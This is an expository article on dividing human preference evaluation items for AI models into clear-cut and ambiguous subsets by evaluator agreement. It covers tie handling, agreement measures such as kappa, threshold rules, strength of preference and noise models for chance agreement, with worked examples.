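# Splitting preference test items into clear-cut and ambiguous subsets by evaluator agreement

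## What preference evaluation measures and why items are split by agreement

Preference evaluation compares AI models by having people read two responses to the same query and say which is better. Researchers use it for open-ended work such as advice, essays or long reports, where there is no answer key. The votes go into leaderboards that rank models, and developers also use them to train reward models, which give any response a numerical score.

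The people who evaluate a pair of responses often disagree about which is better. Some researchers therefore split their test items after the vote into a clear-cut subset, on which the evaluators agreed, and an ambiguous subset, which contains the rest. They report results for each subset separately.

### Votes, ties and win rates

An item consists of one query and two responses to it. In the simplest arrangement, the responses come from two models, A and B, and the evaluator does not know which model wrote which. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, defines a vote Y as 1 if the evaluator prefers B and 0 if they prefer A, and p as the probability that a randomly drawn evaluator prefers B. The models are tied when p = 0.5. Lee calls the difference p − 0.5 the preference margin.

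The margin between two models does not reliably indicate whether individual items are ambiguous. If evaluators unanimously prefer model A on half of the items and model B on the other half, the models tie overall even though no item is ambiguous.

Voting forms often offer more than two options. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models, and choose A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes on models whose versions had not changed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, and found that "both are bad" averaged 17.1%. Votes without a winner are too common to ignore, and researchers treat them in different ways when they compute a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins.

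Lee discards ties, arguing that they carry no information about direction and that leaving them out gives a study its best chance of detecting a difference. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks models on human votes, counts a tie or a "both are bad" vote as half a win in its rating formula. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI work products with those of a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% is the share of its products that graders found better than the human's or as good, so a tie counts as much as a win. For a model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, discarding ties gives 62.5%, half credit gives 60% and full credit gives 70%.

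A further choice arises when several evaluators vote on the same item. The most common vote is the item's majority label, and a win rate can count either single votes or majority labels. Take an invented case of 1,000 items, on each of which three evaluators choose between A and B with no ties allowed:

| Vote on the item | Number of items | Majority label | Votes matching the majority | Evaluator pairs that agree |
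|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 for B | 343 | B | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| 2–1 for B | 441 | B | 67% | 1 of 3 |
| 2–1 for A | 189 | A | 67% | 1 of 3 |
| 3–0 for A | 27 | A | 100% | 3 of 3 |

B gets 3 × 343 + 2 × 441 + 189 = 2,100 of the 3,000 votes, a win rate of 70% by votes. By majority labels, B wins 784 of the 1,000 items, or 78.4%. Both figures are correct, but the second is larger because majority labels leave out dissenting votes, and 441 of the 630 dissenting votes here were for A. If a paper reports only a "win rate of 78%", the reader has to find out whether it was calculated from votes or majority labels.

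### Agreement on one item

Sorting items by agreement requires a measure that can be calculated for each item. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of an item's votes that went to the most common choice. If three of five evaluators choose the same option, percentage agreement is 60%. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) sort their items mainly by this measure in *Beyond Correlation*, a paper on how to test automatic evaluation methods. With two options, three evaluators can produce only 67% or 100%, while five can produce 60%, 80% or 100%.

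The same phrase has another meaning in the literature. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, defines percentage agreement as the share of items in a whole dataset on which the annotators assign the same label. Other researchers report pairwise agreement, the share of evaluator pairs who voted alike. These measures can give very different figures for the same votes. In the invented case, which has 3,000 votes, the evaluators were unanimous on 343 + 27 = 370 items, so agreement in James's sense is 37%. Pairwise agreement is 58%, and the average item has 79% of its votes on the majority side.

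### Agreement across a dataset

Some agreement is luck. Two evaluators who tossed coins would match on half of the items, and if both leaned heavily toward one option they would match more often than that, whether or not they had read anything. Chance-corrected measures take this out. Most of them have the form

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than the overall vote frequencies would produce by chance, and negative values mean less than that. Cohen's kappa is for two evaluators who label the same items. Fleiss' kappa is for any number of evaluators, provided every item has the same number of votes.

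In Fleiss' kappa, observed agreement is the share of evaluator pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. For an item with n votes, n_A for A and n_B for B, that share is [n_A(n_A − 1) + n_B(n_B − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]. With three votes, it is 1 for a unanimous item and 1/3 for a split one. In the invented case, 37% of items are unanimous and 63% are split, so observed agreement is 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 1/3 = 0.58.

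Chance agreement depends on the overall vote shares. Two votes drawn at random from all the votes both go to B with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both go to A with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 0.58, the same as the observed agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.58 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0, even though the evaluators were unanimous on more than a third of the items.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a model should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, had two annotators check 200 pairs of test materials during its construction. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. Because they accepted almost every pair, the data could not show whether they would have agreed on which pairs to reject.

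Kappa also depends on how votes are coded. The calculation above codes each vote by the model that received it. If the responses had appeared in random order and the analyst had coded each vote as "left" or "right", each side would have received about half of the votes. Chance agreement would then be 0.50, and the same votes would give a kappa of about 0.16, so it is worth checking the coding before comparing kappas between studies.

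Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose but is calculated from disagreement: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Its practical advantage is that it allows items to have different numbers of votes. Elangovan and colleagues used it for that reason on MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers in which the number of raters varies by item.

Researchers cannot use any of these coefficients to decide which items to call ambiguous, because chance agreement is a property of the whole dataset. Putting each item's own agreement into the formula for kappa would subtract the same 0.58 from every value and divide by the same 0.42. A unanimous item would score 1 and a split item about −0.59, but the order of the items would not change.

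Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good set of labels. They fitted a probabilistic model to crowdworkers' judgments of word senses and used it to estimate how certain each label was. Splitting items into clear-cut and ambiguous subsets requires this kind of information about each item.

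### How far evaluators agree in practice

Even well-qualified evaluators often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts voted on each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, 57.8% of the pairs had a unanimous vote, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). This kappa corresponds to 71.4% agreement when chance agreement is 50%.

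Lv and colleagues write that their experts disagree on roughly 29% of the pairs, but this figure is the rate at which two experts disagree with each other. A larger share of items, 42.2%, have a dissenting vote, so restricting the clear-cut subset to unanimous items would exclude that much of the data.

In the same dataset, agreement varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Agreement also depends on which responses are compared. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, because a model learns little from a strong report paired with an obviously weak one. Such close comparisons probably lower agreement. The results of Patwardhan and colleagues are consistent with this. Their graders agreed 70.8% of the time on average, counting a tie against a win as half agreement,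 and agreed most often on the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's.

Agreement can be lower still when evaluators can record ties and degrees of preference. MultiPref is a set of about 10,000 comparisons, each with votes from two crowdworkers and two experts on a five-point scale. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, classed 39% of MultiPref's items as diverging, after setting aside those on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large gaps between votes more than small ones, was 0.268. For HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people scored each response for helpfulness, they classed 24% of items as diverging and found a weighted kappa of 0.389.

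*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually high weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 items with three to five evaluators each. The researchers computed it after keeping only the three votes on each item that agreed best and removing the items on which even those three lay far apart. The researchers credit strict recruitment as well as this filtering, and both may have helped. Because the filtering removed much of the disagreement, the figure should not be compared directly with the 0.428 of Lv and colleagues.

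Many preference datasets cannot be split by agreement, because a split requires several votes on the same item, published individually rather than only as an average or majority label. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on their own prompts, so an item there normally has a single vote. Jha had the same problem with PRISM, which assigns one participant to each conversation.

### Reasons for splitting

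Items are most often split by agreement because a fair test needs a settled answer. Suppose two of three evaluators preferred B, and an LLM judge (a language model that votes in place of a person) picks A, agreeing with the third. Marking the judge wrong is weak evidence about its ability, because three other evaluators might have returned the opposite majority. On a 3–0 item, the same mark is stronger evidence but still not conclusive. As Beigman Klebanov and Beigman point out in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, people who in effect choose at random on hard items will occasionally all agree.

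Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the votes. Their own system matched the experts' majority on 65.68% of held-out items, and they attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases. The bound does not hold in general. In the invented case, two evaluators agree only 58% of the time, yet a judge that answered "B" to everything would match the majority label on 78.4% of the items. A majority vote of three varies less than a single evaluator's vote, so a judge can agree with the majority more often than the evaluators agree with each other. James also cites a warning against treating agreement as a hard ceiling. Ambiguous items may well account for much of a system's error, but confirming this requires scoring them separately.

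Disagreement can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a thorough one can vote in opposite directions without either making a mistake. A majority label records only one of these preferences. Putting such items in a separate ambiguous subset lets researchers study them.

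The remaining reason is that an average can hide large differences between two groups of items. Elangovan and colleagues compared labels from language models with labels from people on several tasks. On some of the datasets, the machine labels seemed to match the human majority overall about as well as people matched one another. But the machine labels fell well short on items where people had been unanimous, and appeared to do better than people on items where people had been divided. The overall figure combined a real weakness with an apparent strength that came from noisy human labels. They therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement.

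## Choosing the rule that separates clear-cut from ambiguous items

Anyone who reports results by level of agreement has to decide how much agreement makes an item clear-cut. Researchers have used at least half a dozen rules, and the choice affects how many items count as clear-cut and which ones.

### Rules that count matching votes

Under the strictest rule, unanimity, an item is clear-cut only if every evaluator made the same choice. The analyst then doesn't have to decide how to label split votes, a decision that can greatly change the results. In MultiPref, for example, an item has no expert majority if its two experts disagree. Jha compared several conventions for labelling split votes, such as calling every split a tie or always favouring response A. Depending on the convention, experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite responses on 2.5% to 29.8% of the items. Jha therefore based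 the main analysis on the 2,885 of 10,461 items (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too.

Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of evaluators grows. If 90% of a pool prefers one option, three evaluators from that pool will be unanimous 73% of the time, five 59% of the time, and 25 only 7% of the time. A study with 25 votes per item therefore needs a more lenient rule than unanimity.

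The usual alternative is a threshold on percentage agreement. Elangovan and colleagues use three bands: 100%, at least 80% but less than 100%, and less than 80%. With five votes and two options, these correspond to votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Moving the threshold by one vote can change the subset a lot. In *DramaGrow*, Zhang and Su (2026) had five evaluators compare 135 pairs of AI-written drama scripts. The vote was 5–0 on 81 pairs, 4–1 on 33 and 3–2 on 21. Requiring unanimity would make 60% of the pairs clear-cut, while Zhang and Su's rule of at least four votes out of five makes 84% clear-cut.

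They chose four of five because the verdict then survives the removal of any one evaluator. Removing one evaluator from a 4–1 vote leaves 3–1 or 4–0. Removing one from a 3–2 vote leaves a 2–2 split in three cases out of five, and three of the ten possible three-person panels drawn from the five would reverse the verdict. For a panel of any size, the winning side needs a lead of at least two votes to pass this test. With three evaluators only a unanimous vote passes, and with seven a 5–2 vote does. If evaluators can vote for a tie, three votes for B, one for A and one tie would also pass, although that item fails the four-of-five rule. Five new evaluators might still disagree with a verdict that passes.

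Elangovan and colleagues also sorted items by the number of different labels the evaluators used, to check that their findings did not depend on the bands. On MNLI, a dataset in which five people judge whether one sentence follows from another, 38% of items had two labels and 3% had three. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish a 4–1 vote from a 3–2 vote, since both contain two labels.

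Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, started by defining the ambiguous items. Their "HighVar" (high variance) subset contains items on which at least two evaluators dissent and the minority holds between a third and a half of the votes. To make accidental disagreement unlikely, they used only items with at least four votes, since one dissenter among three evaluators may have clicked the wrong button. Citing earlier research, they suggest that two evaluators making a random mistake might be 100 times less likely than one doing so. A ratio of that size assumes that mistakes are rare and independent, which would not be true if a confusing instruction misled several people at once.

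With five votes and no ties, the HighVar rule and the four-of-five rule split items the same way. With nine votes, an item can be neither clear-cut under the four-of-five rule nor ambiguous under HighVar. For example, a 7–2 vote falls just short of 80% agreement, but the minority's 22% is too small for HighVar.

### Agreed ties and split votes

If five evaluators all vote for a tie, they agree that the two responses are about equally good. If some strongly prefer A and others strongly prefer B, they disagree. A win rate that counts ties as half can be 50% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. *DiRAFT* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic financial transcripts, preserves the distinction by keeping both evaluators' votes on every pair. When the two evaluators prefer different responses, it records two opposing votes instead of two ties, and it reports how many pairs had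 such a conflict.

Some measures of disagreement lose this distinction. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended queries. They ranked the pairs by

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes

An even split between A and B gives 0.5, the highest possible value, and so does a unanimous vote for a tie. A researcher who used this formula to pick out ambiguous items would therefore include items on which everyone agreed.

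In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues try other measures that avoid this problem. Gini impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares, which is the probability that two votes drawn at random with replacement differ. For an item with n votes, pairwise disagreement (1 minus pairwise agreement) equals Gini impurity multiplied by n/(n − 1), so the two measures rank items identically when every item has the same number of votes. Both are 0 when every evaluator votes for a tie.

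The weakness of measures such as Gini impurity is that they treat a tie and a vote for A as equally far from a vote for B. Three votes for B and two for A give a Gini impurity of 0.48. Three for B, one for A and one tie give 0.56, which makes the item look more disputed even though fewer people voted against B. The half-vote formula gives these items 0.40 and 0.30, so it ranks the first as more disputed.

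The measure of disagreement affected Jiang and colleagues' results. Across their full set, reward model scores correlated with average human scores at 0.330. On the 60 most disputed examples, the correlation was 0.129 when they ranked examples by Gini impurity, but 0.322 when they ranked them by the share of evaluators outside the majority. They describe their findings as consistent across methods, but the drop for reward models almost disappears under the second measure.

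Another option is to discard ties before measuring agreement. This can turn two votes for B and three ties into 100% agreement on B. It also removes the most votes from the closest comparisons. Lee found a median tie rate of 21.1% among Chatbot Arena model pairs with a preference margin of 0.1 or less, and ties became rarer as the margin grew.

Keeping ties also has a drawback, because whether an item collects them depends partly on who votes on it. Evaluators differ in how readily they choose a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, individual evaluators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

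### Strength of preference

Many voting forms also ask how much better the preferred response is. The answers fit on a scale from −2 (A much better) to +2 (B much better), with 0 for no preference, and a researcher can classify items by how far apart the votes are. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two evaluators vote on each of 720 items and called an item ambiguous if their votes were at least 3 points apart, as they were for 13% of the items.

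Ratings are 3 points apart only when the evaluators prefer different responses and at least one of them does so strongly. Two slight preferences in opposite directions are only 2 points apart, so the item counts as unambiguous. After Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the ambiguous items, the two evaluators made the same choice on 67% of the rest. Agreement was 93% if a "no preference" vote counted as compatible with any other, so the evaluators still preferred opposite responses on about 7% of the supposedly unambiguous items.

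Removing the ambiguous items also raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, which Dsouza and Kovatchev take as support for their threshold. But removing the widest disagreements would raise kappa whatever had caused them. The same caution applies to *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases. It calls a case ambiguous if the squared distance between two evaluators' ratings, averaged over all pairs, exceeds 0.75. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.863 on the 450 consensus cases and 0.041 on the 217 ambiguous ones. Sorting by disagreement would make alpha higher on the consensus cases even if the evaluators had rated at random.

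A better reason to consider strength is that slight preferences may be less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people voted on the same items again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore kept only the strong preferences for training and testing their reward model. With so few votes, the gap of 15 percentage points could easily be chance, though it is in the expected direction.

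Zhang and colleagues combine ties, direction and strength in four categories:

- High-agreement preferences are items on which no evaluator rejected the response that the majority chose.
- High-agreement ties are items on which most evaluators voted for a tie.
- Diverging preferences are items on which evaluators disagreed about which response was better, excluding those with nothing but ties and slight preferences.
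- Substantially diverging preferences are the part of the diverging group in which each response had at least one evaluator who strongly preferred it.

The diverging group's exclusion rule removes items where the evaluators saw little difference and happened to lean in different directions. It does not affect items on which everyone slightly prefers B, because those evaluators agree on the direction. Substantially diverging items make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. They account for a little over a quarter of MultiPref's diverging items and more than three fifths of HelpSteer2's, although diverging items are a smaller share of HelpSteer2 overall.

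Some items fit none of the categories, such as one with two slight preferences for A and two for B. The categories can also overlap. With five evaluators, an item with three ties and one strong vote for each side would be both a high-agreement tie and a substantially diverging preference. Anyone who reuses the scheme needs to decide in advance where such items go.

### Six items under four rules

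The invented items below each have five votes on the scale from −2 to +2. The unanimity and four-of-five rules ignore how strong each preference is and treat a tie as a third option. The gap rule extends Dsouza and Kovatchev's threshold to five evaluators by using the largest difference between any two votes.

| Item | Votes | Unanimity | Four of five | Gap of 3 or more is ambiguous | Four categories |
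|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2, +2, +2, +1, +1 | Clear-cut | Clear-cut | Clear-cut | Clear-cut (high-agreement preference) |
| 2 | +1, +1, +1, +1, −2 | Ambiguous | Clear-cut | Ambiguous | Ambiguous (diverging) |
| 3 | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Clear-cut | Neither (slight preferences only) |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, +1 | Ambiguous | Clear-cut | Clear-cut | Clear-cut (high-agreement tie) |
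| 5 | +2, +2, +1, 0, 0 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Clear-cut | Clear-cut (high-agreement preference) |
| 6 | +2, +2, +2, −2, −2 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous (substantially diverging) |

Only items 1 and 6 get the same classification under all four rules. The clear-cut subset contains one item under unanimity, four under the gap rule, and three under both the four-of-five rule and the four categories, though not the same three.

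The right label for item 2 depends on why the lone dissenter disagreed. If that vote was a slip, the four-of-five rule classifies the item sensibly. If the dissenter was the only evaluator who noticed a serious error, the gap rule is right to flag the item. The label for item 5 depends on whether a tie vote contradicts a vote for B. Nobody preferred A, so a test of whether an LLM judge can find the better response could reasonably include the item.

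Item 4 does not belong in such a test, because the evaluators agree that neither response is better. Agreed ties are best kept in a separate group, where the correct answer is "tie". The half-vote formula would hide this distinction, since it gives items 3, 4 and 6 the same disagreement of 0.4.

### From items to queries

Evaluators vote on pairs of responses, so a query can be clear-cut for one pair and ambiguous for another. If one model explains a medical test result correctly and another gets it wrong, evaluators will probably agree on which response is better. If both explanations are correct but one is short and the other detailed, they may well disagree. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate AI systems that write long, researched answers, reports that agreement rose substantially when the researchers narrowed the comparison from six systems,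 several of them similar in quality, to one strong, one middling and one weak system.

Researchers sometimes need to classify queries anyway, for instance to decide which to keep in a benchmark. The simplest way is to average over several responses or pairs. Zhang and colleagues did this for WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that uses an LLM judge. For each query, they took the responses of five leading models and, instead of using human votes, had a reward model predict how people would score each response from 1 to 5. They measured how divisive each response was by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, then averaged the five results.

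They then read the 50 queries with the highest averages. In 21, models could either comply or refuse, eight were underspecified, and the other 21 fit neither description. The first two causes lie largely in the query itself, so it makes sense to say some queries tend to divide people.

Averaging agreement across a query's items hides how the items differ. Suppose two queries have four items each, with percentage agreement of 80% on every item in the first and 100%, 100%, 60% and 60% in the second. Both average 80%, but under the four-of-five rule none of the first query's items are ambiguous, while half of the second's are. The average also depends on which models supplied the responses, so the same query can change category when closely matched models replace an uneven pair. A researcher can avoid both problems by classifying the items first, then reporting how many of each query's items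 are ambiguous and which models those items compare.

### When the test's author assigns the labels

Some researchers decide which items are ambiguous when they write them, before anyone votes. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, studied whether earlier answers in a conversation sway a language model's later judgments, such as whether a piece of code is ready for use or a meal is healthy. Temkit wrote 21 items to be clearly positive, 21 to be clearly negative and 21 to be ambiguous. A week later, Temkit sorted the items again without looking at the original labels and gave 60 of the 63 the same label.

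Five outside evaluators then sorted the items independently. By majority vote, they moved 10 items from "ambiguous" to "clear positive", almost half of those Temkit had meant to be ambiguous. They split 2–2–1 on three more items, which therefore had no majority. Agreement among the evaluators was uneven, with an alpha of 0.69 for meals but only 0.28 for code. Temkit's 95% consistency with the original labels shows a stable opinion, but the outside evaluators often disagreed with it. The study's main result did not change under the new labels.

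"Ambiguous" also means something different here, because the outside evaluators voted on whether an item was borderline. Five votes for "ambiguous" would therefore be perfect agreement. In a split based on preference votes, an item is ambiguous when the evaluators choose different responses. An item can be ambiguous in either sense without being difficult for a model. On 79% of the items that Temkit labelled ambiguous, the models gave the same answer every time Temkit asked the question in a fresh conversation.

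Author labels are still useful because they take little effort to produce and do not depend on which evaluators voted. They may also be more reliable when the author has created a specific difference between two responses. Zhang and Su deliberately worsened some of their scripts, for example by making the dialogue less natural, and asked evaluators to compare the altered and original versions. The majority confirmed the intended loss of quality in 27 of 30 cases. Zhang and Su used only confirmed cases to score LLM judges.

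### Using a middle band and fixing the rule in advance

Any single cut-off separates items that are nearly the same. Under the four-of-five rule, one changed vote can move an item from 4–1 to 3–2, and so from the clear-cut subset to the ambiguous one. Adding a middle group for 4–1 items reduces this problem, with unanimous items counted as clear-cut and 3–2 items as ambiguous. One changed vote can then move an item into or out of the middle group, but not directly between the clear-cut and ambiguous subsets.

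Discarding the middle band leaves fewer items to compare. In Zhang and Su's data, the band would contain 33 of the 135 items, leaving 81 clear-cut and 21 ambiguous. Reporting the band instead can be informative. On MNLI, Elangovan and colleagues found that a language model's labels matched the human majority on 89% of the unanimous items, 78% of those in the middle band and 61% of the rest. A steady decline over three groups is more convincing than a difference between two because it is less likely to depend on where the researcher drew one line.

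Many rules are defensible, so a researcher who tries several can end up choosing the one that gives the most striking result. Writing the rule down first prevents this. Jha put decision rules into a dated plan before each run. Under one rule, if expert and crowd votes ranked the models nearly identically, Jha would report that and stop rather than add models in the hope of finding a difference. Zhang and Su chose their 135 pairs before seeing any labels, and fixed their exclusion rules and analysis code before running the test.

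Before seeing the votes, researchers who plan to split items by agreement should specify the voting options, the minimum number of votes per item, the treatment of ties and slight preferences, the cut-off, and what happens to items that fit neither subset. Researchers who reanalyse published votes often know the data already, so they cannot fully commit to a rule in advance. They can still report the result under two or three rules that treat ties and strength of preference differently, and how many items change subset between rules.

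## How many evaluators are needed to keep chance agreement out

The number of votes per item should be set in advance because it affects how many items look clear-cut by chance. When two evaluators agree by guessing, a third who also guesses will disagree with them half the time. But each added evaluator might also misread an easy item and break a unanimous vote.

### Easy items, hard items and coin flips

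In 2009, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman proposed a simple model of this problem in which every item is either easy or hard. All evaluators give the same answer on an easy item, while on a hard one each evaluator independently flips a coin. Researchers see only the votes. Any disagreement shows that an item is hard, but evaluators can also agree on a hard item by chance, so agreement doesn't prove that an item is easy.

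Under a unanimity rule, the clear-cut subset contains all the easy items plus any hard items on which the evaluators all agreed by chance. The noise rate is the share of hard items in that subset.

Let p be the probability that all k evaluators agree on a hard item. (This is not the p of the first section, which was the probability that an evaluator prefers B.) If evaluator 1 picks B with probability q1, evaluator 2 with probability q2 and so on, then

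p = q1 × q2 × … × qk + (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × … × (1 − qk)

The first product is the chance that everyone picks B, and the second is the chance that everyone picks A. If each evaluator is equally likely to pick A or B, p is 0.5 for two evaluators, 0.25 for three and 0.0625 for five.

Suppose a study has 800 easy items, on which evaluators always agree, and 200 hard ones, on which each evaluator picks one of two options at random with equal probability. Two evaluators will agree on the 800 easy items and about 100 of the hard ones, so 11.1% of the 900 agreed items are chance agreements. With three evaluators, all three will agree on about 50 hard items, and the share falls to 5.9%. With five, it is 1.5%.

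In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) allow each evaluator a different coin, which may be biased to reflect personal leanings. p is smaller when evaluators lean in opposite directions and larger when they lean the same way.

### Estimating noise from the disagreements

In a real study, the researcher knows the number of items, n, and the number with at least one dissenting vote, d, but not how many items are hard. The d items are hard, and some of the n − d items on which all evaluators agreed may be hard too.

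If there are h hard items in total, the probability that exactly d of them show a disagreement is

C(h, d) × (1 − p)^d × p^(h − d)

where C(h, d) is the number of ways to choose d items out of h. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assume that every value of h was equally likely before the vote. The probability of each h, given d, is then proportional to this expression. They look for t0, the smallest number for which the probability of more than t0 hard items is below 5%. With 95% confidence, the noise rate is then at most

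gamma = (t0 − d) / (n − d)

In their main example, two evaluators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and the coins are fair. Kappa is 0.8, which researchers usually take as a sign of good data. About 100 of the agreed items are probably hard, because two fair coins match as often as they differ. The 95% limit is about 125 items, and they put gamma at 13.8%. Gamma would fall to 5% only if the two evaluators disagreed on no more than 33 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

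Using more evaluators greatly reduces chance agreement. When three evaluators agree on 850 items, gamma is 7.7%. When five evaluators agree on only 660 items, gamma is 5%, even though kappa is only about 0.64. Five evaluators guessing at random would rarely all agree, so nearly all of the unanimous votes must come from easy items.

A noise rate of 13.8% can affect a benchmark. If 125 of 900 labels are coin flips, two equally good systems could by chance differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test.

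To get p for the formula, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate the bias of each evaluator's coin from the items on which evaluators disagreed. With two evaluators, this method cannot detect coins that lean the same way, because every disagreement has one vote for each side. When the coins do lean the same way, the estimate of p is too low, and so is gamma.

### Kappa as an estimate of the share of easy items

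Let e be the number of easy items, h the number of hard ones, and q the chance that two evaluators match on a hard item. They always match on easy items, so their observed agreement should be about (e + qh) / (e + h). Suppose also that all evaluators flip the same coin, and that A and B are as common on easy items as on hard ones. The chance agreement in kappa's formula is then q as well, and

kappa = [(e + qh) / (e + h) − q] / (1 − q) = e / (e + h)

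Kappa estimates the share of easy items. With 800 easy and 200 hard items, observed agreement between two evaluators is 0.9 and chance agreement is 0.5, which gives a kappa of 0.8. One-fifth of the items in a dataset with a kappa of 0.8 are therefore hard, though many researchers would use the whole dataset as a test.

Preference votes usually have a much lower kappa. The three experts in Lv and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.428. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace a human evaluator, treats agreement of 0.2 or more as a usable shared signal in preference data. The table gives the expected noise rate among unanimous items at these levels, assuming that votes on ambiguous items are fair coin flips and that evaluators make no slips on clear-cut ones.

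| Share of easy items | Two evaluators | Three evaluators | Five evaluators | Seven evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 43% | 39.9% | 24.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 5.9% |

To keep the expected noise below 5%, a study would need four evaluators in the first case, six in the second and eight in the third. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) describe three to five as common practice in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. If the model held for Lv and colleagues' data, about a quarter of their unanimous pairs would be unanimous by chance. Telling two models apart can take even more ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common measures.

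Kappa is a poor guide to the share of obvious items when its assumptions fail. Abar and Loken (2010), in *Peirce's i and Cohen's κ for 2×2 Measures of Rater Reliability*, simulated two evaluators on data in which half of the items were obvious and the evaluators guessed on the rest. Kappa averaged 0.50 when the obvious items were evenly divided between the two categories and each evaluator guessed "yes" half the time. It fell to 0.40 when 90% of the obvious items belonged to one category, and to 0.29 when the categories were balanced but one evaluator guessed "yes" 10% of the time and the other 90%.

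A 90/10 split between categories can easily arise in preference evaluation, because one model may win nearly all the easy items. A researcher can balance the categories by swapping the labels A and B on a random half of the items before computing kappa. In Abar and Loken's example, this gives a kappa of 0.50, but the correction only works if evaluators are about equally likely to pick either response on hard items.

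Another option is Aickin's alpha, a coefficient that estimates the share of easy items directly. It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha and counts chance agreement only on the hard items. In a worked example from AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, two clinicians gave the same diagnosis to 65 of 100 patients with back pain. Kappa is 0.322 and Aickin's alpha is 0.405. The correct value is unknown, but the gap shows that kappa is only a rough estimate.

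### What a tie option changes

Random votes match less often when evaluators can also vote for a tie. If each evaluator votes for a tie on a hard item with probability t, and otherwise picks A or B with equal probability, then

p = t^k + 2 × [(1 − t) / 2]^k

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. If evaluators chose ties at that rate on hard items, p for three evaluators would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. In the example with 800 easy items, the noise rate would fall from 5.9% to 3.5%.

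A very high tie rate increases chance agreement. If evaluators voted for a tie 80% of the time on hard items, three of them would all agree on 51% of those items. Almost all of these agreements would be ties, so they would do little harm if the researcher kept agreed ties in a separate group.

Discarding tie votes produces much more chance agreement. If three evaluators each choose A, B or tie with equal probability on hard items, the votes left after removing ties would all be for the same response on 52% of those items.

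Ties can also reduce agreement on easy items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, evaluators who used more ties agreed less with the group's consensus.

### The cost of unanimity

Suppose each evaluator picks the wrong response on 5% of easy items. All k evaluators get an easy item right with probability 0.95^k. A unanimity rule therefore sends about 14% of easy items to the ambiguous subset with three evaluators and about 23% with five.

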